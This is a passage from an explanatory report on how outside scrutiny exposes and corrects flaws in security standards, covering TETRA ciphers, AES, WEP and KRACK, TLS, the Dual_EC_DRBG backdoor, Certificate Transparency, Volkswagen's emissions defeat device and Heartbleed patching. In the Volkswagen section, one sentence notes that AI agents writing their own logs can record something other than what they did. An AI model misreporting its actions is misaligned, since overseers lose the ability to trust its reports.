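ETSI developed three new ciphers, TEA5, TEA6 and TEA7, and initially planned to keep them secret too, which Murgatroyd said governments had strongly recommended. Three months after the disclosure, its committee reversed this plan, and ETSI (2023) announced that it would publish all seven TEA ciphers and the authentication algorithms, and invited academic review. It published them in 2024.

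Alich and colleagues were among the first outsiders to examine the ciphers that ETSI published. They chose TEA3, which emergency services outside Europe use, and found that the part of the cipher holding the key splits into two halves. It therefore repeats after about 2⁴⁰ steps instead of the 2⁸⁰ that its size would allow. This would have led to an attack on about three-quarters of all keys if one input to the cipher had been at least 32 bits long, but it has only 29. They concluded that the design is odd and unnecessarily weak but not broken in practice. They also found that ETSI's published text described one step wrongly, so following it would have meant analysing a cipher that no radio uses. They had to rely on the code that Midnight Blue had recovered from a radio.

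The published texts also let outsiders see that TEA7 has an effective key of only 56 bits. Buyers could learn the effective key length within two years of TEA7's introduction, compared with 28 years for TEA1.

Other parts of TETRA remain secret. In July 2023 ETSI advised TEA1 users to add end-to-end encryption, a second layer that vendors sell separately. Two years later, according to heise's *Digital public authority radio*, Midnight Blue examined one such product, made by Sepura. Its design was also covered by non-disclosure agreements, and it reduced a 128-bit key to 56 effective bits, apparently for export reasons and without customers being clearly told.

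### The competition that chose AES

In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited anyone in the world to submit a cipher to replace its ageing encryption standard, DES, on condition that the full design be public. It accepted fifteen candidates in August 1998. Rival designers had the skill and the motive to attack each other's work, and they broke one candidate, Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST reduced the field to five in 1999, and in October 2000 chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001.

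The AES competition gave reviewers about two years to study the candidates before any product depended on the winner. Reviewers also had an incentive to find flaws, because breaking a well-known candidate makes a cryptographer's reputation. When the winner was chosen, researchers had attacks on seven of the ten rounds of scrambling in the 128-bit version of AES, but these needed impossible amounts of data. In 2011 Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger found an attack on all ten rounds, but it is only about four times faster than trying every key.

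AI has not changed that position much so far. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a new attack on a shortened version of AES. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. The attack still reaches only seven rounds and needs an impractical amount of data (The Hacker News, 2026).

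The same project found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK was one of nine candidates in the third round of a NIST selection process when the model Claude Mythos Preview halved HAWK's effective key strength in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. Expert reviewers had missed the weakness for years. No deployed product depended on HAWK, so the flaw harmed nobody. If the weakness had been found ten years after adoption, replacing HAWK would have been slow and expensive.

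Comparing AES with A5/2 and TEA1 does not isolate the effect of publication, because NIST also wanted a strong cipher, while the designers of A5/2 and TEA1 had to produce weak ones. A fairer comparison is between A5/1 and the published cipher KASUMI, which the mobile industry used to build both A5/3 and the first encryption for third-generation phones. The GSMA's 2022 guidance rates KASUMI as "still strong" in third-generation phones, twenty years after the cipher's publication. But the politics had also changed by the time of KASUMI. A5/1 and A5/2 date from the 1980s, when governments did not want civilians to have strong encryption.

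### Published but poorly reviewed

Wi-Fi's first security scheme had a public specification but was still insecure. The IEEE, an engineers' association, included Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP) in its 1997 standard for wireless networks. In October 2000, Jesse Walker of Intel argued that WEP was unsafe at any key size. In 2001, Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed how an eavesdropper could recover the key, and by 2007 other researchers could do it in about a minute. The weakness had gone without public notice for about three years, and the IEEE took nearly four more to approve a replacement, in June 2004.

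WEP's flaws were easy for a specialist to see. Its designers used a known cipher, RC4, in a way that repeated its output, an error cryptographers had warned about for decades. Publication gave cryptographers a chance to notice the error, but nobody had arranged for them to review the design before products shipped.

The 2004 replacement, sold to consumers as WPA2, received much better scrutiny. In *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005) proved that its four-way handshake, in which a device and an access point agree on a fresh key, keeps the key secret and assures each side of the other's identity. In October 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, of the Belgian university KU Leuven, published *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, or KRACK. An attacker within radio range could make a device reuse encryption material, then decrypt traffic that WPA2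 should have protected and, in some configurations, forge messages. The flaw was about 13 years old and affected nearly every device that followed the standard correctly.

The proof was correct. It covered the secrecy of the key and the identity of the parties, and KRACK violates neither. Its model did not cover when a device should start using the agreed key, or what should happen if the device installed the same key twice. Other researchers had analysed the encryption that follows the handshake, also with reassuring results. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in his blog post *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that people had examined the handshake and the encryption separately, and apparently nobody had looked closely at how they connected.

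Green put much of the blame on the IEEE, complaining that it developed the standard in private meetings and that ordinary researchers had trouble getting its documents. An IEEE programme offered free copies, but only six months after publication, when makers had already built the design into their products. This fits Nottingham's point that fees deter independent reviewers.

Cost is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The 2005 proof was evidently written with access to the text, and for most of those 13 years anyone could download it for free. Vanhoef has also described finding the flaw while reading OpenBSD's source code for a different paper. He noticed a call to a function that installs keys and wondered what would happen if it ran twice, a question the specification had not prompted in 13 years. Open-source code thus helped expose a flaw that the open standard had made universal.

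In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger modeled WPA2 in enough detail to include the reinstallation of keys. They proved that the repaired protocol resists key reinstallation attacks.

### Two ways of standardising TLS

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts most traffic on the web. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes every version for free, along with its drafts and mailing lists. Researchers still found serious problems in versions 1.0 to 1.2 for more than fifteen years, which suggests that price and closed meetings are not the main obstacles to review.

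*Reactive and Proactive Standardisation of TLS* (Kenneth Paterson and Thyla van der Merwe, 2016) compares two periods in the development of TLS. Up to version 1.2, the IETF released a design, researchers attacked it, and the IETF or software makers patched it. The patches were often partial, because replacing the flawed component would have stopped older software from connecting.

In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher found that a server's error messages could help an attacker decrypt a recorded session in SSL, the predecessor of TLS. The first version of TLS, released a year later, kept the vulnerable method and gave makers instructions for hiding the revealing errors. Each maker had to get the workaround exactly right. Nineteen years after Bleichenbacher's discovery, Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young found that 27 of the 100 most popular web domains still had servers vulnerable to a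 variant of the attack. TLS 1.3 removed the method.

The IETF asked for analysis of TLS 1.3 before releasing it. The first draft appeared in April 2014 and the final text in August 2018, after 28 drafts. Academic teams modelled the drafts as they came out, and in February 2016 they met the designers at a workshop, "TLS 1.3: Ready or Not". Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016) built a symbolic model of the tenth draft and proved that it met its main security goals. When they added a proposed feature that let a client prove its identity later in a connection, they found that an attacker could impersonate the client. The IETF changed the design before the flaw reached any users.

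Paterson and van der Merwe attributed the timing of the change to three developments. Automated tools could now handle a protocol of this size, more academics were taking part, and the incentives had shifted. For years, researchers had earned more recognition for breaking a deployed protocol than for improving a draft. A series of well-publicised attacks between 2011 and 2015 gave the IETF a reason to ask for help, and attention to the new version made early analysis worth publishing.

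Early analysis of TLS 1.3 missed an attack that Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described in *Selfie* in 2019, less than a year after the protocol's release. An attacker could trick a computer into connecting to itself when it believed it was talking to a partner. The attack applied only where two parties shared a secret key in advance and each could act as either client or server, an arrangement the proofs had not covered. This was the same kind of gap as the one behind KRACK, but its consequences were much smaller.

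How old TLS and SSL versions finally disappeared from use is a matter for the later section on correcting flaws in a standard.

### Inspection without the power to correct

Researchers sometimes find a weakness quickly and publish it clearly, but the standards body does nothing. In June 2006 NIST published four methods for generating random numbers, which computers need to create keys. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted, used two constants whose origin the document did not explain. At a conference in August 2007, two Microsoft employees, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that the constants could have a hidden relationship. Anyone who knew the secret number linking them could see about 32 bytes of output and predict everything the generator produced afterwards. Shumow and Ferguson could not tell whether anyone had that number.

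NIST kept the method in its standard. The standard let makers generate their own constants, but products seeking federal certification had to use the published ones. The security company RSA had made the method the default in its BSAFE software library in 2004, although many cryptographers assumed nobody would choose it, because it was far slower than the three alternatives.

A leak, rather than the technical finding, prompted the correction. In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. Within days NIST advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG, and in April 2014 it removed the method from its draft revision, nearly seven years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. Reuters had by then reported that the NSA paid RSA $10 million to make the method its default. The NSA has never publicly confirmed a backdoor,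 but many specialists now treat its existence as fact. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, states without qualification that there was a backdoor.

Juniper Networks added the method to its firewall software in 2008, a year after Shumow and Ferguson's talk, using a constant of its own. A prompt withdrawal by NIST would have given the company a strong reason not to adopt the method. In December 2015 Juniper disclosed that someone had inserted unauthorised code. Checkoway and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, found that an intruder had replaced Juniper's constant in 2012. Whoever held the matching secret could have decrypted customers' private network traffic for about three years.

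In the cases below, how long a weakness went unseen has little to do with how long the response took.

| Design | Could outsiders read it? | In a standard from | Weakness shown publicly | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5/1 | No | Early 1990s | 2000 | A5/3 added in 2002, but A5/1 still in use in 2025 |
| TEA1 | No | 1995 | 2023 | ETSI published its ciphers in 2024 |
| WEP | Yes | 1997 | 2000 | Replacement approved in 2004 |
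| WPA2 handshake | Yes | 2004 | 2017 | Makers began releasing patches the same year |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Yes | 2006 | 2007 | NIST removed it in 2014 |

KRACK took longer to find than the flaws in the other two published designs but was the quickest to fix, partly because makers could repair it without losing compatibility with older equipment. Fixing Dual_EC_DRBG required only a decision to delete it. In July 2014 an outside panel that reviewed NIST's procedures recommended that the agency hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary.

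### The seeds behind NIST's elliptic curves

Dual_EC_DRBG also damaged trust in designs that had nothing wrong with them. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to create digital signatures and shared keys. One of them, P-256, now helps secure much of the web. The NSA had supplied a starting number, or seed, for each curve. Anyone could check that a standard scrambling function turned each seed into its curve's parameters, so the NSA could not have chosen the parameters directly. But it could have tried a great many seeds until one produced a curve with a secret weakness, and it did not explain how it had chosen the seeds.

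Specialists mostly thought it unlikely that the NSA had chosen the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves to produce weak ones. Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, argued that the NSA would have needed to know of a weakness that public researchers had not found in more than 15 years. Bernstein and Lange (2017) described how someone free to choose among about 2⁷⁰ seeds might have found a curve in a hypothetical weak class. The suspicion persisted, even though Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, pointed out that the seeds were separate from the constants in the random number generator.

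The accepted story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had made the seeds in 1997 from a joke sentence and then forgotten the wording. Solinas died in early 2023. Later that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the sentence.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), published on 16 October, traced the seeds of the NIST elliptic curves to an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, rather than to a sentence. Anthropic credits its Claude model with the discovery. Valsorda independently rewrote the procedure and confirmed it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The seed for P-256, for example, comes from a clock reading in the early hours of 16 August 1997.

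This sharply limits what the NSA could have done. If it had been free to pick any second in 1997 or 1998 (about 63 million choices) and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed, it would have had roughly a billion possibilities, or 2³⁰. That is about a trillionth of the number the Bernstein and Lange technique required. Valsorda considers this far too few to find a curve in a rare weak class, and now recommends the NIST curves over Bernstein's competing design.

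The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda could not find a rule that explains which ones were left out. He suspects the original software may have had a bug, or used up some of the random numbers in checking its results. A short description of the procedure in the 2000 standard would have let anyone repeat the calculation and probably prevented 26 years of suspicion about the curves.

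## What a standard interface shows an outside observer

A cryptographer can read a specification to learn what products are supposed to do, but has to test the products in use to find out what they actually do. Because products on the internet share interfaces, an outsider can run the same test on millions of machines without buying any of them.

### Scanning the whole internet

*ZMap* (Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013) presented a free program that let one ordinary computer contact every public IPv4 address in under 45 minutes. IPv4 is an internet addressing scheme that allows about 4.3 billion addresses. A computer that offers a service listens on a numbered port, and by convention secure websites use port 443. The TCP standard defines how a listening computer answers a request to connect, so the reply has the same form whoever made the machine. ZMap sends one request to a chosen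 port at each address and records which addresses reply. Another program can then complete the connection and collect whatever the service gives any visitor.

Older scanners were slow largely because they tracked every request and waited for an answer. ZMap does not track requests. It treats addresses as numbers and finds the next one by multiplying the current number by a constant and taking the remainder after division by 4,294,967,311, the smallest prime above 2³². With a suitable constant, the sequence reaches every address exactly once, in an order that looks random, so no single network gets a flood of requests. ZMap also puts a code in each request, computed from the address and a secret. The code affects the reply in a predictable way, so ZMap can recognise a genuine reply without storing the request.

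The scanning tool ZMap found about 98% of listening computers by sending one request to each address. In 2010 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, needed three machines and three months to survey the security certificates of the world's websites. With ZMap, the same job took one machine less than ten hours.

In January 2013 a researcher disclosed flaws in software for UPnP, a standard that helps home routers, printers and similar devices find each other. The flaws let an attacker take over a device remotely and affected 6,900 products from 1,500 vendors. No vendor could have measured the whole problem, but Durumeric and his colleagues wrote a test in about four hours and ran it across the internet in under two hours. They found 15.7 million devices that strangers could reach, of which about 3.4 million ran vulnerable versions. The count of vulnerable devices depended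 on the devices identifying their software correctly. Researchers can avoid this by testing for the flaw itself, as they did for Heartbleed in 2014.

Some weaknesses appear only when someone compares many machines. Durumeric and colleagues found 44,600 certificates with keys that anyone could break, because devices with poor sources of random numbers had produced keys that shared a mathematical factor. The owner of one such device could have examined its key alone and seen nothing wrong.

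Attackers can use the same tool. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) counted 307 research papers based directly on ZMap data, but also two families of malicious software that had adopted the tool between 2021 and 2023. ZMap generated 35% of all TCP scanning traffic in early 2024, mostly for security companies and from cloud providers. Scanning therefore speeds up both attackers and defenders, as in Anderson's model, while repair stays slow. The 2013 paper estimated that an attacker could have infected all 3.4 million vulnerable UPnP devices in about the time it took to count them.

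A scan of the usual ports also misses a great deal. Durumeric and colleagues cite a finding that only 3% of ordinary web services and 6% of encrypted ones run on their conventional ports. More importantly for security, a scanner records only what a machine shows it, so an attacker who shows something different to selected victims can go unnoticed.

### The DigiNotar breach

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser needs evidence that the computer at the other end belongs to the bank. The server sends a certificate, a file that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust, signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the name.

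Any trusted authority can normally sign a certificate for any site, so a break-in at one authority endangers every site. In 2013 Durumeric and colleagues used scans to count 1,832 certificates that gave their holders this signing power, belonging to 683 organisations in 57 countries. Most authorities published no list of what they had signed, but the scans found a signing certificate that an authority had given to a Turkish transit operator by mistake. Someone later used it to sign a false certificate for Google's sites.

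DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that issued certificates for the government and ordinary websites. In *Black Tulip*, the final report by the security company Fox-IT, Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) traced the first break-in to 17 June 2011. The intruder reached the signing servers on 1 July and produced the first false certificate on 10 July.

DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it could find and hired investigators. By the end of the month it believed it had contained the intrusion. It did not promptly tell its customers or the authorities, which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticised in *Operation Black Tulip*.

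One certificate that DigiNotar had missed was valid for every address ending in google.com. From 4 August, attackers used it to impersonate Google to people in Iran, which exposed their email and passwords. Requests to check that certificate came from 298,140 internet addresses, about 95% of them Iranian. The public found out in late August, after an Iranian user posted on a Google forum about a warning from the Chrome browser. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys Google used for its own sites, a protection that most other sites lacked.

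Browsers had a standard way to check with DigiNotar whether a certificate was still valid, but it did not help. According to *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), the status server would normally return "good" for a certificate it had no record of, because "good" meant only that nobody had revoked the certificate. On 1 September, DigiNotar changed the setting so that the server reported unknown certificates as revoked.

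Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had altered the logs. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September.

### How Certificate Transparency works

Engineers at Google responded by designing a public record that no certificate authority could alter. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2013), published through the IETF, specifies the system.

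1. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a near-final version to several public logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a set period, usually a day.
3. The authority puts the timestamps in the finished certificate, and the browser checks them when it connects.
4. Monitors read the logs and alert site owners to new certificates in their names.

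The signed timestamps are only promises, so outsiders need a way to check that operators keep them. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, here 32 bytes, and makes it practically impossible to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. The log's operator hashes every certificate, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this pairing until one hash remains, called the root. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Changing any certificate changes the root, which the operator signs and publishes.

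An inclusion proof lets an auditor check that a certificate is in the tree without downloading the rest. In a log of eight certificates, the proof for the third consists of the hash of the fourth, the joint hash of the first two and the joint hash of the last four. The auditor combines these in order with the hash of the third certificate and checks that the result matches the published root.

The proof for a log of n certificates needs about log₂ n hashes, so each doubling of the log adds only one hash. A log of a billion certificates needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, while a list of every certificate's hash would take up 32 gigabytes.

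A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added certificates, without changing or removing old ones. Suppose the log held four certificates yesterday and holds eight today. The operator supplies the joint hash of the four new ones, and the auditor combines it with yesterday's root. If the result matches today's root, the first four certificates are unchanged and in the same order. Logs of other sizes can need more hashes, but a log of a billion certificates never needs more than about 31.

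These proofs do not stop an operator from showing different trees to different people, since each tree could be consistent with itself. Laurie explains in a later draft that people can detect this by comparing roots and asking for consistency proofs. An operator might also sign a timestamp and never add the certificate, but anyone who has seen the timestamp can ask for an inclusion proof, and failure to supply one is evidence against the operator.

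A requirement to log certificates would have made browsers reject the false Google certificate from DigiNotar unless it carried signed timestamps. With those timestamps, the certificate would have appeared in a public log by about 11 July, more than three weeks before the attacks in Iran began, and Google would have known that it had not requested the certificate. The intruder could have altered DigiNotar's own records but not those of an independent log operator.

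### Symantec, Entrust and the power to act

The logs make a false certificate visible, but somebody has to recognise it as false. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) points out that a monitoring service can find every certificate issued for a customer's site, but only the customer knows which ones it asked for. A small business that never checks gets little direct benefit.

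In September 2015, Google's engineers found a certificate for google.com in the logs that Google had not requested. Staff at Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it as a test. Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, used the logs to find more improper Symantec certificates, and the inquiry spread to partner companies that had issued certificates on Symantec's behalf.

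In March 2017 Google said that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt because Symantec had not properly supervised the partners. Symantec called this exaggerated, and said that only 127 certificates were improper and that no consumer had suffered harm. Symantec counted certificates with known errors, while Google included those that nobody could vouch for. Google's number seems more relevant to deciding whether to trust an authority, since browsers rely on the checks having been done. Google announced a phased removal that year, and Chrome rejected all certificates from Symantec's old system by October 2018. Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert.

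Entrust lost its place among trusted certificate issuers for different reasons. It had issued more than 20,000 certificates that lacked a required piece of information, and in 2024 it resisted revoking them within the five days that industry rules allowed. These errors did not give any attacker a false identity. Google objected to a pattern of broken rules and unkept promises to improve, and announced in June 2024 that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates that November. Mozilla and Apple made similar decisions. Chrome used the logs' timestamps to separate new certificates from old ones, so existing customers could keep theirs until they expired.

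Browser makers could act in both cases because they decide which authorities their software trusts. The cryptographers who exposed Dual_EC_DRBG had no such power, and NIST kept the method for years. The drawback is that a few companies can end an authority's business. Google in particular makes the most widely used browser, operates logs and does much of the checking.

Chrome has required logging for all new publicly trusted certificates since April 2018. Apple followed later that year and Firefox in 2025. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, states the intention that browsers will eventually refuse unlogged certificates. The main browsers now do so, using the 2013 version of the protocol.

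The remaining weakness in 2026 is dishonesty by log operators. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* warns that transparency fails if operators collude with a certificate authority. Browsers reduce the risk by requiring timestamps from more than one operator. Google also runs a monitor that takes timestamps seen by Chrome users who have opted in and checks that the certificates are in the logs. This check is useful but depends on a single company.

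Engineers are also developing Merkle Tree Certificates, which build the proof of logging into the certificate and keep it small when signatures must resist quantum computers. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) applies the design to the software behind mobile networks.

### Volkswagen and the diagnostic port

Certificates suit this kind of inspection unusually well because a certificate is itself data, so a log contains the actual thing outsiders want to check. For most machines, an interface gives only a description of what the machine does, and the maker usually writes the software that produces it.

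US law has required a standard diagnostic port (OBD-II) on new cars since the 1996 model year. Any mechanic can plug in an inexpensive reader and see the fault codes on any make of car. The car's diagnostic system must detect failures that could raise emissions to more than 1.5 times the limit. Volkswagen still sold diesel cars in the United States for years with software that cheated on emissions tests, and it took measurements of the exhaust on the road to expose the cheating.

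A study that was not looking for cheating led to its discovery. In road tests, European researchers had found diesel cars emitting four to seven times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted to test American models, which had to meet stricter limits. According to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016), the aim was to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. West Virginia University won the contract, worth about $69,000.

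For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW, which the report called Vehicles A, B and C. They fitted each car with portable measuring equipment and drove it along five routes in California. One was mostly motorway, three ran through Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and one climbed about 1,000 metres into the hills and came back down. They also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. The California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, tested the two Volkswagens in its laboratory on the official driving cycle.

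| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | On the five routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | About a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the hill route |

Even on its cleanest route, the Jetta emitted roughly 30 times as much as in the laboratory. Ordinary differences between road and laboratory could explain only a small part of the increase. The equipment and passengers made the Volkswagens about a tenth heavier than in the official test, and hills increase emissions. But the engines were already warm, which normally lowers emissions, and the researchers checked their portable equipment against the laboratory's instruments. The Los Angeles city route largely followed the streets on which engineers had based the official cycle. The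 BMW, which carried a heavier load, met the limit on four of the same five routes.

The researchers' report gave regulators a discrepancy to pursue, although it did not generalise beyond the three cars or accuse anyone of cheating. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, and on 3 September 2015 its engineers admitted to the Air Resources Board that the cars contained a "defeat device". The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a formal notice on 18 September. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and fully turned on the emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving, emissions were up to 40 times the standard.

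Thompson and colleagues had checked all three cars with a tool that reads fault codes from the engine computer, and found none. The diagnostic system looks for broken parts, and the Volkswagens' parts worked, but the company's software used them less on the road. The same engine computer ran the emission controls and produced the diagnostic data, so a mechanic with a standard reader had no independent source to compare it with. The equipment on the exhaust pipe was independent of Volkswagen's software. Logs of AI agents' actions can also differ from what the agents did if the agents write the logs themselves.

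The official test was standardised too, which helped Volkswagen cheat. It followed a published speed profile that lasted about half an hour, so programmers could write software to recognise it. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues blame the combination of a standard test and regulators who examined the car only from outside. A published test lets outsiders repeat a result, but it also lets a dishonest maker design a car that complies only during the test. The EPA told makers in September 2015 that it would add tests designed to catch defeat devices, and Carder and colleagues suggested "surprise" driving cycles in a 2016 presentation.

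### Access to the software itself

Outsiders could also have looked for the cheating in the cars' software, but this was legally risky in the United States. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, including car software. In 2015 the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked for exemptions for security research and repair. Car makers objected, and so did the EPA, which wrote in July that owners might use the exemptions to alter their engines and pollute more. Two months later the agency accused Volkswagen of using engine software that increased pollution on a far larger scale. The Librarian of Congress, who decides on such exemptions, granted them in October, but they took effect only a year later.

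Legal access alone probably would not have exposed Volkswagen sooner. Engine software is large, and before the road tests few people had a reason to search it for a defeat device. Afterwards, Contag and colleagues knew what to look for and could automate the search. They tested about 900 versions and found a potential defeat device in more than 400, spanning eight years, according to *How They Did It*. They also identified a second family of defeat devices in Fiat Chrysler cars.

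## How a security fix reaches running machines

After someone finds a vulnerability, the fix usually passes through several organisations before it protects anyone. Shared code saves some work because one fix can serve every product that contains it. But each company that uses the code has to add the fix to its own version and send that version to its customers, and some do this slowly or not at all.

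### The stages and the exposure window

A correction goes through six stages:

1. Someone discovers the flaw.
2. The finder reports it to the people who wrote the code.
3. The authors confirm the report and write a fix.
4. Each maker whose product contains the code adopts the fix.
5. The maker tests and releases an update.
6. The owner of the machine installs it.

The exposure window is the sum of the five delays after discovery:

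exposure window = reporting + fixing + adoption + release + installation

The last part of the window is usually the most dangerous, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Open-source developers reveal a fix as soon as they add it to the public code, so adoption, release and installation all happen while attackers can read it. A company that makes a whole product and keeps its code secret reveals the fix only when it releases the update. Attackers can then compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, but customers only have to install the update.

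The figures below are invented, and give the delays in days for one typical machine.

| | Reporting | Fixing | Adoption | Release | Installation | Whole window | After the fix is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole maker, closed code | 3 | 60 | 0 | 7 | 20 | 90 | 20 |
| Shared open code, prompt maker | 3 | 20 | 25 | 12 | 20 | 80 | 57 |
| Shared open code, slow maker | 3 | 20 | 120 | 30 | 20 | 193 | 170 |

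The prompt maker's customers are protected 10 days sooner than the sole maker's customers, but they spend almost three times as long exposed to attackers who can read the fix. If the people who write the shared code worked twice as fast, the slow maker's customers would gain only 10 days out of 193.

Authors can shorten the public part of the window by telling makers about a flaw privately, under an embargo, so that everyone releases an update on the same day. Embargoes are harder to keep with more makers, and they fail if someone else finds the flaw in the meantime.

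Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 cases from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software companies. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to released fix was between 96 and 119 days. They also cite measurements of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, in which silent automatic updates took 27 days to reach half the machines and manual updates took 41. In one study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7% did not fully remove the flaw, so the process had to start again.

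### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source library that many servers use for TLS encryption. It let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and the server's private key. The flaw first appeared in a March 2012 release of OpenSSL and remained for two years.

The fault was in OpenSSL's code, not in the TLS standard. OpenSSL did not follow the specification for an optional feature called Heartbeat, while other TLS libraries either handled the feature correctly or did not support it. Microsoft's web server did not use OpenSSL and was not vulnerable.

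A Google employee, Neel Mehta, found the flaw on 21 March 2014, and Google repaired its own servers that day. Google told the OpenSSL team 11 days later, on 1 April. A Finnish company, Codenomicon, found the flaw independently on 2 April. OpenSSL released a fix on 7 April, six days after Google's report, after learning that two groups knew of the flaw. The internet companies Cloudflare and Akamai had early warning, and several Linux distributors got less than a day's notice. Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper learned of the flaw along with the public.

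Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), estimated that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable. The upper figure counts the 60% of these sites that supported Heartbeat, multiplied by the 91% of those that ran server software known to use OpenSSL. The lower figure counts only sites with features introduced in the same OpenSSL release as the flaw.

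The busiest sites reacted fastest. All but five of the top 100 were safe within a day, and all of them within two days. The researchers saw the first attempted attack on the networks they monitored 21 and a half hours after the disclosure. Two days after the disclosure, 11.5% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. The share fell quickly for about two weeks, then almost stopped falling, and was still 3.1% on 4 June. Both percentages are slightly low, because the researchers' scanner wrongly reported between 6.5% and 10.5% of machines as safe.

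Patching stalled partly because many of the remaining machines were hard to patch. In a scan of the whole internet on 24 April, 56% of the vulnerable machines were embedded devices such as printers, firewalls and security cameras. The researchers thought owners probably had no way to update many of these devices. All of them depended on their manufacturers to adopt OpenSSL's fix.

Hosting companies, which run servers for many customers, slowed patching in some cases and sped it up in others. Two days after the disclosure, ten networks, mostly belonging to hosting companies, contained more than half of the vulnerable machines. When several of those companies updated their systems on 22 and 23 April, the share of encrypted servers that were vulnerable fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day.

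Durumeric and colleagues also tested whether warning operators helps get machines patched. They emailed a random half of 4,648 contacts responsible for vulnerable machines, excluding embedded devices, on 28 April and the other half on 7 May. After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had begun patching, compared with 26.8% of the group still waiting for its email. All 17 operators who replied to a follow-up survey said they already knew about Heartbleed. Their most common explanations for the machines that were still vulnerable were that they did not control them directly or that their own scans had missed them. The experiment was possible only because a common protocol let outsiders find the vulnerable machines, so inspection helped patching directly.

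Installing the update was not enough, because an attacker might already have copied a server's private key. The owner also had to create a new key, get a new certificate and have the old one revoked. Of the popular sites that were still vulnerable two days after the disclosure, 73% had installed the fix a month later, but only 10% had replaced their certificates. Of those that had replaced them, 14% kept the same key, so the new certificate gave no protection.

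A second study, Dumitraș (2014), found a somewhat higher replacement rate. Three weeks after the disclosure, over 73% of the affected certificates had not been reissued and over 87% had not been revoked. The first study started with sites that were still vulnerable after two days, so it left out the most careful owners. Cost may also have discouraged revocation. Cloudflare estimated that revoking all its customers' certificates would add about $400,000 a month in network traffic costs.

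### How updates reached Android phones

Android phones have a much longer supply chain than most websites. Google builds Android from its own code and open-source projects such as the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Chip companies write software for their hardware, phone makers adapt the result to each model, and mobile operators may test it or ask for changes before it reaches customers.

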